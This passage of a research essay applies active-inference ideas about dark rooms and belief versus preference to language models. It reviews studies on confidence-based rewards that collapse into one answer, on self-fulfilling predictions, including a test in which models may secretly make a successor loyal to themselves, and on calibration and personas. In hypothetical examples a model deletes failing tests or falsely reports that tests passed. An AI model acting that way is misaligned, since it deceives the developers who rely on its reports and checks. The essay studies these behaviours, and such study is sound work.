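Wilson and colleagues also conclude that people will have to govern highly empowered agents by influencing their preferences instead of relying on external constraints. A maze with three actions is weak support for such a broad claim, and the developers of a language model have no separate list of preferences to edit.

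### From actions back to observations

Kulveit and colleagues think language models already fit much of active inference, but in an atypical way. They compare training to perception, because the model adjusts its predictions to text much as a brain adjusts to sensory input. Its outputs are actions because they can change the world. People publish them, carry out the plans in them and learn from them, and other software takes them as input. Some of the resulting text may end up in later models' training data.

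Kulveit and colleagues argued that language models in 2023 mostly lacked the link from action back to perception. Animals continually perceive the results of what they do, whereas developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, mostly on data that did not include the effects of the previous generation's actions. The researchers expected this feedback loop to tighten in three ways: later models could train on text that earlier ones had written, developers could fine-tune models on their conversations with users, or models could learn continuously while in use.

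They also note that a model's output becomes part of its input, with nothing to distinguish the two. They compare this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences, and suggest separating the model's text from the user's. The distinction matters because a tuned model's probabilities can be forecasts of what someone else will write when it continues the user's text, but they determine what the model does when it writes its own answer.

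Since then, developers have partly closed the loop between action and observation within individual tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes reinforcement learning on 24,667 programming tasks and 50,275 search tasks with real tools. The model can run a command, read the result and choose its next step, and its reward depends on the outcome.

Actions and observations are easier to tell apart in tasks where a language model runs commands. A model might print the command that runs a program's tests with probability 0.95, while an accurate forecast of the tests passing would be only 0.3. The reward for passing is a third quantity. The command's probability is clearly part of a policy, because it is neither a forecast that the tests will pass nor a measure of how good passing would be.

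Kulveit and colleagues predicted that a tighter loop would lead models to change the world to match their predictions. In these programming tasks, the reward comes from the test results, so training can teach a model to fix a program whether it predicts the tests will pass or fail.

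## Dark rooms and self-fulfilling predictions in language models

A language model in pretraining cannot seek out a dark room, because its developers choose the text it has to predict. Suppose half of that text is transcripts of people counting aloud, with an average surprise of 0.1 per token, and half is poetry, with an average of 4. A reader who wanted as little surprise as possible would skip the poems. The model cannot skip them, so it can lower its average surprise only by getting better at predicting the text it is given.

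This changes if training also counts the model's surprise at its own output. If the text has answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the model's average surprise on that text cannot fall below 0.61. But its average surprise on its own output, −Σ p(y) ln p(y), depends only on the probability p(y) it gives each answer. This quantity, the model's entropy, falls to zero if the model always writes A or always writes B.

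Training a model on its own output does not by itself make that output more predictable. If a model answers A 70% of the time and then learns from those answers as if people had written them, A makes up 70% of its training examples on average, so the average update is zero. Chance imbalances can add up over many rounds, but a steady push requires rewarding the model for answers it is already confident about. Several groups of researchers trained models with this reward in 2025.

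### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

They wanted to improve reasoning without paying people to supply correct answers. Most of them worked with Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for low entropy. It matched or outperformed models trained on 60,000 examples with correct answers. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* applies a similar reward to the meanings of answers, and reports that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 33.7% to 51.6% on math tests.

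Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used "self-certainty", which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from giving every token an equal chance. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 58 updates on 7,500 competition problems and compared it with one rewarded for correct answers:

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Confidence reward | Correct-answer reward |
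|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| School mathematics | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Writing programs | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

These results do not look like a dark room. The model's answers became longer, and it started to explain its reasoning before writing code.

The gains probably come mostly from abilities the models already had. A smaller model went from 0.2% to 71.1% on the school mathematics test, but before training it had answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. It is very unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic in 58 updates without seeing a correct answer. *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds little improvement in models already tuned to follow instructions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from about ten updates on a single unlabelled example, even in a model whose pretraining text the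 researchers had carefully cleaned to avoid contamination.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains the gains as "sharpening". With a majority-vote reward, the model answers a question many times and gets 1 for each answer that agrees with the most common one. Under the formula for a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.7, that probability would rise to 0.945 after one round and 0.992 after two. This helps if the answer is correct, but the model becomes just as sure of a popular misconception.

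He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases the training only strengthened the answer the model had preferred at the start, right or wrong. Yet when they trained it on six problems where it mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. The sharpening seems to carry over to other problems, so it can help where the model already leaned towards the right answer, even if training reinforces mistakes on the problems it uses.

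### When training goes on

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about double its level before training. On the largest and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to give almost every problem the same final answer.

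He and colleagues tried five rewards based on confidence or agreement and found the same rise and fall. They varied the learning settings, but nearly all of these settings affected only when the decline began. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 updates. Zhao and colleagues stopped most of their runs after 50 to 117 updates, so their good results do not show that self-certainty stays safe in longer training. When Zhao and colleagues trained for longer, self-certainty held up better than entropy, and He and colleagues found that it declined relatively slowly.

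The collapses took different forms. The one most like the original dark room occurred when Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using an entropy reward. After a few updates, the model produced the same character again and again, whatever the prompt. Each character made the next one easy to predict, just as each moment in a dark, silent room makes the next easy to predict.

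Rewarding the model for the total probability of its answer instead led to very short answers. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer has a probability of 0.00003. The model can raise its reward by giving shorter answers, much as a person could avoid surprise by shutting her eyes.

Under majority voting, a model can earn full reward for a wrong answer if all its attempts agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a model trained on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it worked out the formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0.

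In such cases, only the final answer is predictable like a dark room. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens before its standard answer, and its reward did not depend on those tokens. *Co-rewarding* (2025) finds that collapse under majority voting barely changed performance on programming and general knowledge tests, since the reasoning before the answer stayed largely intact. Confidence and entropy rewards concentrated probability on a small set of tokens, which affected other tasks differently. So "minimising surprise" can have quite different effects depending on which part of the output the reward covers.

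### One answer for every question

The number of practice problems strongly affects whether training remains stable. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters for 600 updates on problem sets of different sizes. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, its answers to the same problem soon agreed almost completely, and many were still correct. It had settled on an answer for each problem, which resembles forming a fixed habit more than hiding in a dark room.

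*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why training on more problems can be worse. In its simplified model, each problem has two possible answers and its own parameter, and one shared parameter pushes all the answers in the same direction. With N problems, each separate parameter gets only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter gets the signal from all of them. If the model becomes confident about the separate problems before a small accidental bias in the shared parameter grows too large, it keeps different answers for them. Otherwise the bias grows until every problem has the same answer.

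Suppose the model takes three votes on each problem and initially gives the leading answer a probability p. The average push towards that answer is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which reaches its maximum of 0.096 when p is 0.79. Above that point, the problems resist the shared bias instead of amplifying it. The number of problems at which collapse begins is roughly:

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[0.096/F])

Here δ is the size of the accidental bias and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer. If p is 0.62 and δ is 0.01, collapse begins at around 220 problems when λ is 0.2 and at around 900 when λ is 0.1.

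Ding tested the idea in a small neural network of the type used for language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, though calculations made before training predicted which runs would collapse no better than assuming that all of them would. The mechanism doesn't require the model to like the answer 0, because one answer that works everywhere is easier to learn than thousands that each work once.

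Training on a small set of questions does not guarantee good results either. Shafayat et al. and He et al. found that models could train on a small test without collapsing. But *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that when a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a 2024 mathematics competition, agreement among its answers rose much faster than in training with correct answers, and its accuracy did not rise with it.

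### Frozen answers and a frozen judge

Two attempts to stabilise this kind of training had opposite results. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every problem before training, then kept those answers fixed. Training remained stable, and the model did about as well as it had at its peak when the votes changed during training. Zhao and colleagues used the original model as a fixed judge of confidence. After about 100 updates, the model in training began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. The judge gave this easy text a high score, and accuracy collapsed.

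The frozen answers tied each reward to a particular problem, so always answering 0 would have earned nothing on a problem whose stored answer was 12. The frozen judge scored whatever text the model produced, so the model could search for text that was easy for the judge. Zhao and colleagues avoided this by updating the judge along with the model, but in longer runs with other rewards, a changing standard allowed the model to drift.

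He and colleagues had more success with a number puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model checked its own solutions, which was much easier than finding them. The checks became less accurate at around 200 updates, when the model seemed to be exploiting them, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The reward still came from the model, so whether a wrong answer can be rewarded matters more than where the reward comes from.

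### Predictions that the model carries out

A language model can also fulfil its predictions without any of these rewards, because it writes by drawing each token from its own probabilities. Suppose it predicts that an AI assistant in a certain situation would deceive its developers 45% of the time. If it then writes the assistant's part, the assistant it writes will deceive them 45% of the time, whether or not anything in the model's training favoured deception.

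An optimistic prior leads to action by creating a prediction error for the agent to remove. The language model can act without such an error, because the probability it assigns to an action sets how often it takes that action. But if the software always chooses the most probable token, a 0.51 forecast of deception leads to deception every time, and a 0.49 forecast never does.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people write about AI affects what models do. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. AIs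 behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two options. In one, it had to design its own successor. It could make the successor follow the developers' specification, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the rest:

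| Pretraining text | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they had not covered, while the small effect of the documents about bad behaviour did not carry over. The lower rates after filtering suggest that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the evidence for self-fulfilling good behaviour is stronger than for bad behaviour.

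The model may also have learned reasons for acting well, not just a prediction that AIs do so. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the other option, and those about good behaviour often showed an AI considering a bad action before choosing a good one. The test asked for a single choice between two written options, which Tice and colleagues intended as a measure of how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. It doesn't show whether the model would behave the same way during a long task with real tools. The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition.

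### After later tuning

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model trained on text about well-behaved AIs kept most of its early advantage. When both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made the bad choice 9% of the time in covered situations, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

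The model whose pretraining included documents about badly behaved AIs ended up behaving better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the increase in bad choices lasted. So the effect of a pessimistic forecast on later conduct depends partly on when it appears in training.

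The tuning slightly worsened the model that had the best record beforehand. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the tuning examples, which dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while their questions were about deception and power. They did not test the reinforcement learning that developers now use to train models in reasoning and programming, and it could change the results in either direction.

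When a model's forecasts of its own behavior are self-fulfilling, their accuracy also cannot help the model or its developers decide which forecast to prefer. If the model predicts that it will choose badly 45% of the time and then does, its forecast is accurate. A forecast of 9% would be just as accurate if the model then chose badly 9% of the time.

### Predicting bad behaviour and preventing it

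The woman who expects to drink too much also prefers to stay sober, so she can try to prevent what she predicts by taking less cash with her. A language model would likewise need to keep its predictions separate from its preferences.

Suppose a model is about to repair a program. It estimates a 30% chance that it will delete a failing test if it can edit the test files, and a 2% chance if it has read-only access to them. If it also has a standard by which deleting the test is bad, and that standard affects its choice, it can ask for read-only access before it starts. If it has only the forecast, it will start work with edit access and delete the test 30% of the time.

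Asking for read-only access would not prove that the model has such a standard. It might ask only because careful programmers often do so in its training text. Researchers could check by telling the model that the files are already locked. A model that asks in order to prevent the deletion should then stop asking, while one that is copying a cautious style may continue. The researchers could also tell the model that the test is obsolete and that deleting it would be fine. The forecast of deletion would then give the model no reason to take precautions, even if the probability stayed at 0.3.

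Tice and colleagues' questions cannot test for this ability, because each one ends after a single choice and leaves the model no later behaviour to prevent. The documents they added work more simply, by changing the forecast itself, as if the woman had come to believe that people like her stay sober. This may be very effective, but the researchers, rather than the model, prevent the behaviour.

### Which dark-room answers carry over

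Friston's answer was that a dark room is surprising to a creature whose model predicts something else. A KL penalty works similarly for a language model, by penalizing departures from a reference model's predictions. Suppose the reference model answers 0 with a probability of 0.001. Always answering 0 would then have a KL divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9. Shafayat and colleagues multiplied the divergence by 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.007. If agreement rose from 60% to 100%, the reward would rise by 0.4, so the penalty would have to be nearly 60 times as strong to cancel the gain. A stronger penalty would also hold back useful changes. As the frozen judge shows, text can also be easy for a fixed model to predict and still be useless. Nor does a KL penalty discourage a bad action that already has a high probability under the reference model.

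The reply that hunger would eventually drive the agent out of the dark room hardly applies to language models. A model that answers 0 to everything has no growing need, and its reward stays at the maximum. Developers can make up for this by testing the model on problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy falls, but then it is the developers who care about the drop, not the model. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of their largest dataset was enough to find a good stopping point.

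These experiments count even more strongly against Fisher and Hohwy's idea that a changing world makes an agent move on. A larger supply of new problems made collapse more likely, because the same answer could earn the reward on all of them.

Curiosity might help in principle, but rewards for low entropy penalise the uncertainty that makes exploration useful. Ding added a bonus for variety across answers to different problems. This stopped all the answers from becoming the same, but the neural network's answers came to share another pattern, and accuracy still suffered. The bonus rewarded variety rather than information, so this only partly tests whether curiosity would help. A better test would reward an agent for finding out whether its program worked.

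The explanation that people leave dark rooms because they predict they will is much more convincing when applied to self-fulfilling predictions in language models. Sun and Firestone worried that theorists could invent such a prediction to explain any behaviour. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the text that shapes a model's predictions and then measuring its choices. Such a prediction can therefore have content beyond the behaviour it explains, and the model needs no further mechanism to act on it. But these predictions can produce bad conduct as well as good, and they offer little protection once a reward for confidence starts to change them.

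Optimistic predictions are equally strong, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs retained most of this optimism in its predictions through later tuning. But the predictions were optimistic because the researchers had decided which choices were good before they generated the documents.

A separate standard for good outcomes works in both cases, provided that an outcome cannot meet it just by being predictable. Correct answers, working programs and checked arithmetic can all serve as this standard in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several ways to make voting safer, including one that intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Under a standard for conduct, 9% must count as better than 45%. Developers can apply this standard themselves during training,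 but a model needs to be able to use one while it acts if it is to foresee and prevent its own bad behaviour.

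## Which replies to the conflation charge hold for tuned language models

Defenders of active inference mostly answer the conflation charge by arguing that their agents have something like both beliefs and desires, whatever terms appear in the equations. Their replies rest on different assumptions about how an agent works, and researchers can check many of these in tuned language models.

### "Belief" as a technical term

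Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer reply that "belief" in the equations means only a probability distribution, so calling a goal a belief implies nothing about psychology. This reply extends easily to language models, because a network's output is a probability distribution over tokens whatever its developers trained it for, and calling that distribution a belief in that technical sense does no harm.

But people often want the ordinary sense of "belief" as well. If a tuned model refuses a request for a poison recipe with probability 0.99, that probability counts as a belief in the technical sense even if it came entirely from reward. The technical sense therefore doesn't justify saying that the model is 99% sure of something.

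Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how far a tuned model's answers can depart from the distribution it describes. They asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.7 and 0.3. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and produced probabilities, so always answering A has an error of 0.3. Over five tasks of this kind, the average error was 0.52 when the model gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it described the distribution.

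The description was easy, since the model could copy the numbers from the request. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The researchers first had the model answer each question as 100 different people, specifying their age, income, party and other details, and its answers had an average error of 0.46. When the model estimated the overall distribution directly, the error was 0.22. So the model had information about how opinions vary that its separate answers did not reflect.

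The reply about terminology therefore holds for tuned models, but a defender who relies on it cannot also treat a tuned probability as the model's confidence that something is true.

### Separate preferences

Newer active inference agents keep their preferences in matrix C. Wilson and colleagues think this makes the agents' behaviour easier to explain, because an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs and preferences separately to work out why it acted. They contrast these agents with deep networks that learn to map inputs directly to actions.

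The reference model and the reward are also separate while a language model is being tuned, but the finished network outputs only their combination, such as the 0.76 probability for answer B in the earlier example.

Someone with the weights from before and after tuning can at least isolate the change. Jang and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the weights after supervised tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and then added back different amounts of the difference. The model's average error in producing requested distributions was 0.236 with none of the difference, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 1.25 times the difference. The change can therefore be scaled up or down, but it includes everything the model learned at that stage, such as how to follow instructions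 and lay out an answer, and not only preferences. Removing all of it just restores the pretrained model.

Changing only the prompt is a better way to test whether one tuned network can keep beliefs and preferences apart. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called glubbing and listed how many hours 100 people spent on it, with an average of about 45. One version described glubbing as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, another gave better grades for fewer hours, and a third gave no grades. GPT-4 gave roughly the right average in every version, but when asked for the first number of hours that came to mind, its answers leaned towards the hours with better grades.

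This resembles the proposed experiment with red and blue rooms, because the researchers changed what was good without changing what was typical, and only one of the two outputs changed. The evidence is limited, since GPT-4 is an old model and may have been imitating people, who show the same bias. In a related test with everyday quantities, many of its spontaneous answers were absurd, such as 3.7 for the number of calories in a day. Still, the glubbing result suggests that a network without a matrix C can represent what is typical and what is good separately enough to use them for different outputs.

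The reply about separate preferences thus fails for the tuned probability but may hold for the network that produces it. Even if it does hold there, nothing in the network is labelled as a preference, so an observer cannot easily inspect the network's preferences, an ability that Wilson and colleagues value.

### Calibration before and after tuning

Junker and colleagues also want an agent to revise its preferences by a different rule from the one it uses for its beliefs. Language models seem to do this, since pretraining corrects their predictions and reward-based tuning favours answers that score well. But both kinds of training adjust the same parameters, so tuning meant to change the preferences may also change the beliefs.

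Calibration is one way to check. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is regularly too confident, a simple adjustment could lower its average surprise, and pretraining is likely to make such an easy improvement.

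Suppose a model answers questions that have two possible answers each, and it gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7, but that answer is correct only 60% of the time. The model's average surprise at the correct answers is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673, so training on prediction pushes the probability down. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer, its average reward is 0.54 at a probability of 0.7, 0.52 at 0.6 and 0.60 at 1. Training on this reward pushes the probability up to 1, although the favoured answer is still correct only 60% of the time. A KL penalty would stop the rise before 1 but would not reverse it.

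OpenAI observed the effect early. Its technical report on GPT-4, from 2023, found that tuning hurt calibration even when accuracy improved, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured it in six newer open models. They used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them. If a group has an average probability of 0.8 and 60% of its options are correct, its gap is 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

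| Model | Before tuning | After tuning, plain text | After tuning, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The chat format, which marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's, made calibration slightly worse, but tuning caused most of the decline. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format, so the models had either learned more answers or produced more of those they had already learned, while their probabilities became less reliable. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds a related problem in Llama 2, whose chat version was more sensitive to question wording than the pretrained version.

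These comparisons do not show that reward was responsible, because the tuned models had also learned from example answers. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the stages for one model, Mistral 7B, which was still fairly well calibrated after supervised tuning but much worse after direct preference optimisation. However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised tuning can harm calibration by itself. When Jang and colleagues tested how well OLMo 2 produced requested distributions, the error grew at every stage, from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference optimisation and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their test does not measure calibration, but its results also suggest that reward accounts for only part of the change.

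Poor calibration is not a sure sign of preference either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models, which had not been trained on any reward, became badly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. They were underconfident because their most common answer to a school problem was nearly always right, but they gave it in a much smaller share of attempts. Conversely, *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) describes a reward based on the model's own confidence that improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

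Much therefore depends on what developers reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average. Developers could reward accurate confidence instead, and the model's confidence would then behave much more like a belief, even though it came from a reward.

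Multiple-choice tests are also a flawed way to study beliefs, because the probability of printing B is both an answer and a forecast. Tuning may only stop it from being a forecast and leave the model's beliefs intact elsewhere. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers a better test, because its models had to predict other people's decisions. It compared 120 pretrained models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games. The pretrained model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

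The tuned models did better on games that people played only once and on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts predictions towards what people approve of, which works until players start to retaliate or bear grudges. The pretrained models still won 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt explicitly asked what a human would do, which suggests that the tuned models didn't lose just because they were choosing on the player's behalf instead of predicting the choice.

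This is strong evidence against the reply that beliefs and preferences follow different rules. The hungry woman can come to like milk more without getting worse at predicting whether her flatmate will buy it, but tuning a language model to give answers that people like seems to change its forecasts of what people do.

### What could play the part of precision

Van de Cruys and colleagues held that one state can work as either a goal or a belief, depending on its precision. A tuned model's weights are fixed during use, so precision could affect it only through something that varies between contexts.

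The temperature setting makes all the probabilities more or less concentrated, which makes it look like a candidate, but it affects forecasts and choices alike, and its range is limited. Jang and colleagues found tasks where GPT-4o gave one option such a high probability that restoring a 70 to 30 split would require a temperature of about 17, while the maximum allowed is 2.

The markers in the chat format are more promising, because a model's token probabilities are forecasts in the user's turn but a policy in its own. Tuned models respond to this difference. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the median entropy of a tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions was 0.02 on its own side of a chat and 1.74 on ordinary web text. When the model read answers written by itself and by four other models, its entropy was lowest on its own, especially in the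 assistant's turn. The pretrained version's entropy was almost the same on its own text as on the others'.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the markers also affect how confident a model is in a claim. They showed tuned models a question with a proposed answer, presented as either the assistant's words or the user's, and asked how confident the model was that the answer was correct. They tested all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, even though the evidence for it was the same in both versions.

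G. and Lindsey also found a signal inside the network that tracks how surprising the latest token was. Raising this signal made the model less certain of what came next, and lowering it made the model more certain. This is the closest thing to precision in these studies, since it adjusts confidence to the context without changing the weights.

But precision is supposed to decide whether an agent revises a prediction or acts to fulfil it. In one experiment, G. and Lindsey asked a model to think of a food, then started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The model's uncertainty rose if haggis was not the food it would probably have chosen. An agent driven by an optimistic prior would try to return to its original food. G. and Lindsey measured the uncertainty but not whether the model tried to do this, so their result doesn't show that the change in confidence serves a goal.

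In a language model, confidence also doesn't seem to determine the direction of fit. If the user has typed "Once upon a", the model may give "time" a probability of 0.99, but this is still only a forecast of the user's next word. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.4 in its own turn and the software draws it, the model has acted. The direction of fit depends on whose turn it is, so the reply is right that the same kind of state can have either direction, but wrong about what decides between them.

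### Predicting what the Assistant would say

Some defenders of active inference say that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will. On the corresponding view of language models, a tuned model still only predicts text, but now predicts what a particular assistant would say. The idea goes back to "Simulators", a 2022 essay by a writer known as janus. In G. and Lindsey's summary, the essay treats a pretrained model as a simulator that can run any character found in its training text and has no identity of its own.

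In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extend this to tuned models. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and tuning then refines one of them, called the Assistant. A model that refuses the request for a poison recipe with probability 0.99 is therefore predicting that the Assistant would almost certainly refuse. The paper also discusses a stricter version, in which every training example is evidence about what sort of character is speaking. Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading of tuning would then describe how the model updates its beliefs about that character.

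The best argument for the view is that it explains some odd results. A model trained to write insecure code that nobody asked for may also start to say that it wants to harm people. This does not happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code, although the code is much the same. A preference for insecure code would not explain why the effect spreads beyond code or why it depends on the prompts.

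Evidence about the Assistant's character explains both. Suppose the model starts with a 0.01 probability that the Assistant is malicious. If a malicious assistant would slip in insecure code half the time and a decent assistant would do so 1% of the time, a single example raises that probability to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0099), or about 0.34. If the user asked for insecure code and both kinds of assistant would supply it, the probability stays at 0.01.

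Other findings are consistent with this. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model replied in German, though it had seen no examples of such replies. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs worked similarly. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotions in the internal activity of both pretrained and tuned models, so tuning does not seem to create the Assistant's emotional side from nothing.

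The original picture of a simulator with no identity fits tuned models less well. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had a tuned Llama model play characters such as a pirate and a dragon, then asked it in character whether it had written various texts. For these distinctive characters, the answers depended on how much less surprising a text was to the character than to the Assistant. G. tried replacing the Assistant with 22 other characters in this comparison, and none accounted for the answers as well. This result fits the persona selection model as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes it, with tuning giving the Assistant a privileged place without removing the other characters.

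The strongest evidence against pure prediction comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and give Claude a harmless problem about dice if it lands heads, or a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" with probability 0.88 and "tails" with 0.01. The preference for the nicer task appeared across 50 variations, including ones that swapped heads and tails, while the pretrained version usually stayed near 50%.

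This is a terrible forecast for a fair coin. Counting only heads and tails, the model gives heads a probability of 0.989. That forecast has an average surprise of 2.25, compared with 0.69 for an even forecast. The model is predicting what the Assistant would like to happen, even though the Assistant is not speaking and has no control over the coin. This looks much more like an optimistic prior than anything in the calibration results does.

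Marks and colleagues accept that this counts against treating tuned models as pure predictors, but they mention explanations that would preserve much of that view. The Assistant's traits may leak into other characters' words, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant. Tuning might also have made the model avoid any text that leads towards a harmful request. Under the first two explanations, the model could still be simulating something, but it would not simply be predicting what the next speaker says.

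G. and Lindsey conclude more generally that tuning moves a model from simulating a character towards acting as one. They cite the model's unusual confidence on its own text. In OLMo 3, this confidence was absent after pretraining. After supervised tuning it appeared only in the assistant's turn, and after preference optimisation it spread to other formats. But a model that was only good at predicting a very consistent character would also be confident about what that character will say next. The coin case is better evidence because a fair coin has no character to learn.

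### False, trivial or testable

Sun and Firestone worried that explaining behaviour by self-predictions is either false or trivial, and the same worry applies to the persona view. If "the Assistant" means whatever character would produce the model's output, every output confirms the view. Checking the accuracy of the token probabilities would not test the view either, because those probabilities are self-fulfilling. If the Assistant is a specific character with measurable traits, the view could be false, and the coin flips suggest that its strictest version is false.

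Marks and colleagues say that behaviour very unlike any human's or fictional character's would count against their view, though they admit such cases are often hard to judge. Language models sometimes say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradict themselves about whether 3 + 5 is 8. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an author who wrongly believes that water boils at 50 degrees and has a character say so. They may be right about these examples. But very little could refute the persona view if lifelike behaviour counts as support for it and strange behaviour is attributed to the model's limitations.

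*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more strictly, requiring consistent values so that the persona and the situation together predict behaviour. Researchers could test for this by measuring the Assistant's values in some situations, writing down what a character with those values would do in others, and only then looking at what the model does in those situations.

The most useful cases would be those where the character and the reward predict different behaviour. Suppose a model has been honest in every conversation that researchers examined, but its training on programming tasks accidentally rewarded it for claiming that failed tests had passed. If it then lies about tests but stays honest about everything else, the reward predicts its behaviour better than an honest character does. If it also becomes somewhat less honest in unrelated conversations, that supports the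 persona view, on which the false claims would be evidence that the Assistant is a liar. A defender of the persona view could still describe a character who lies only about tests, but would have to do so before seeing the results.

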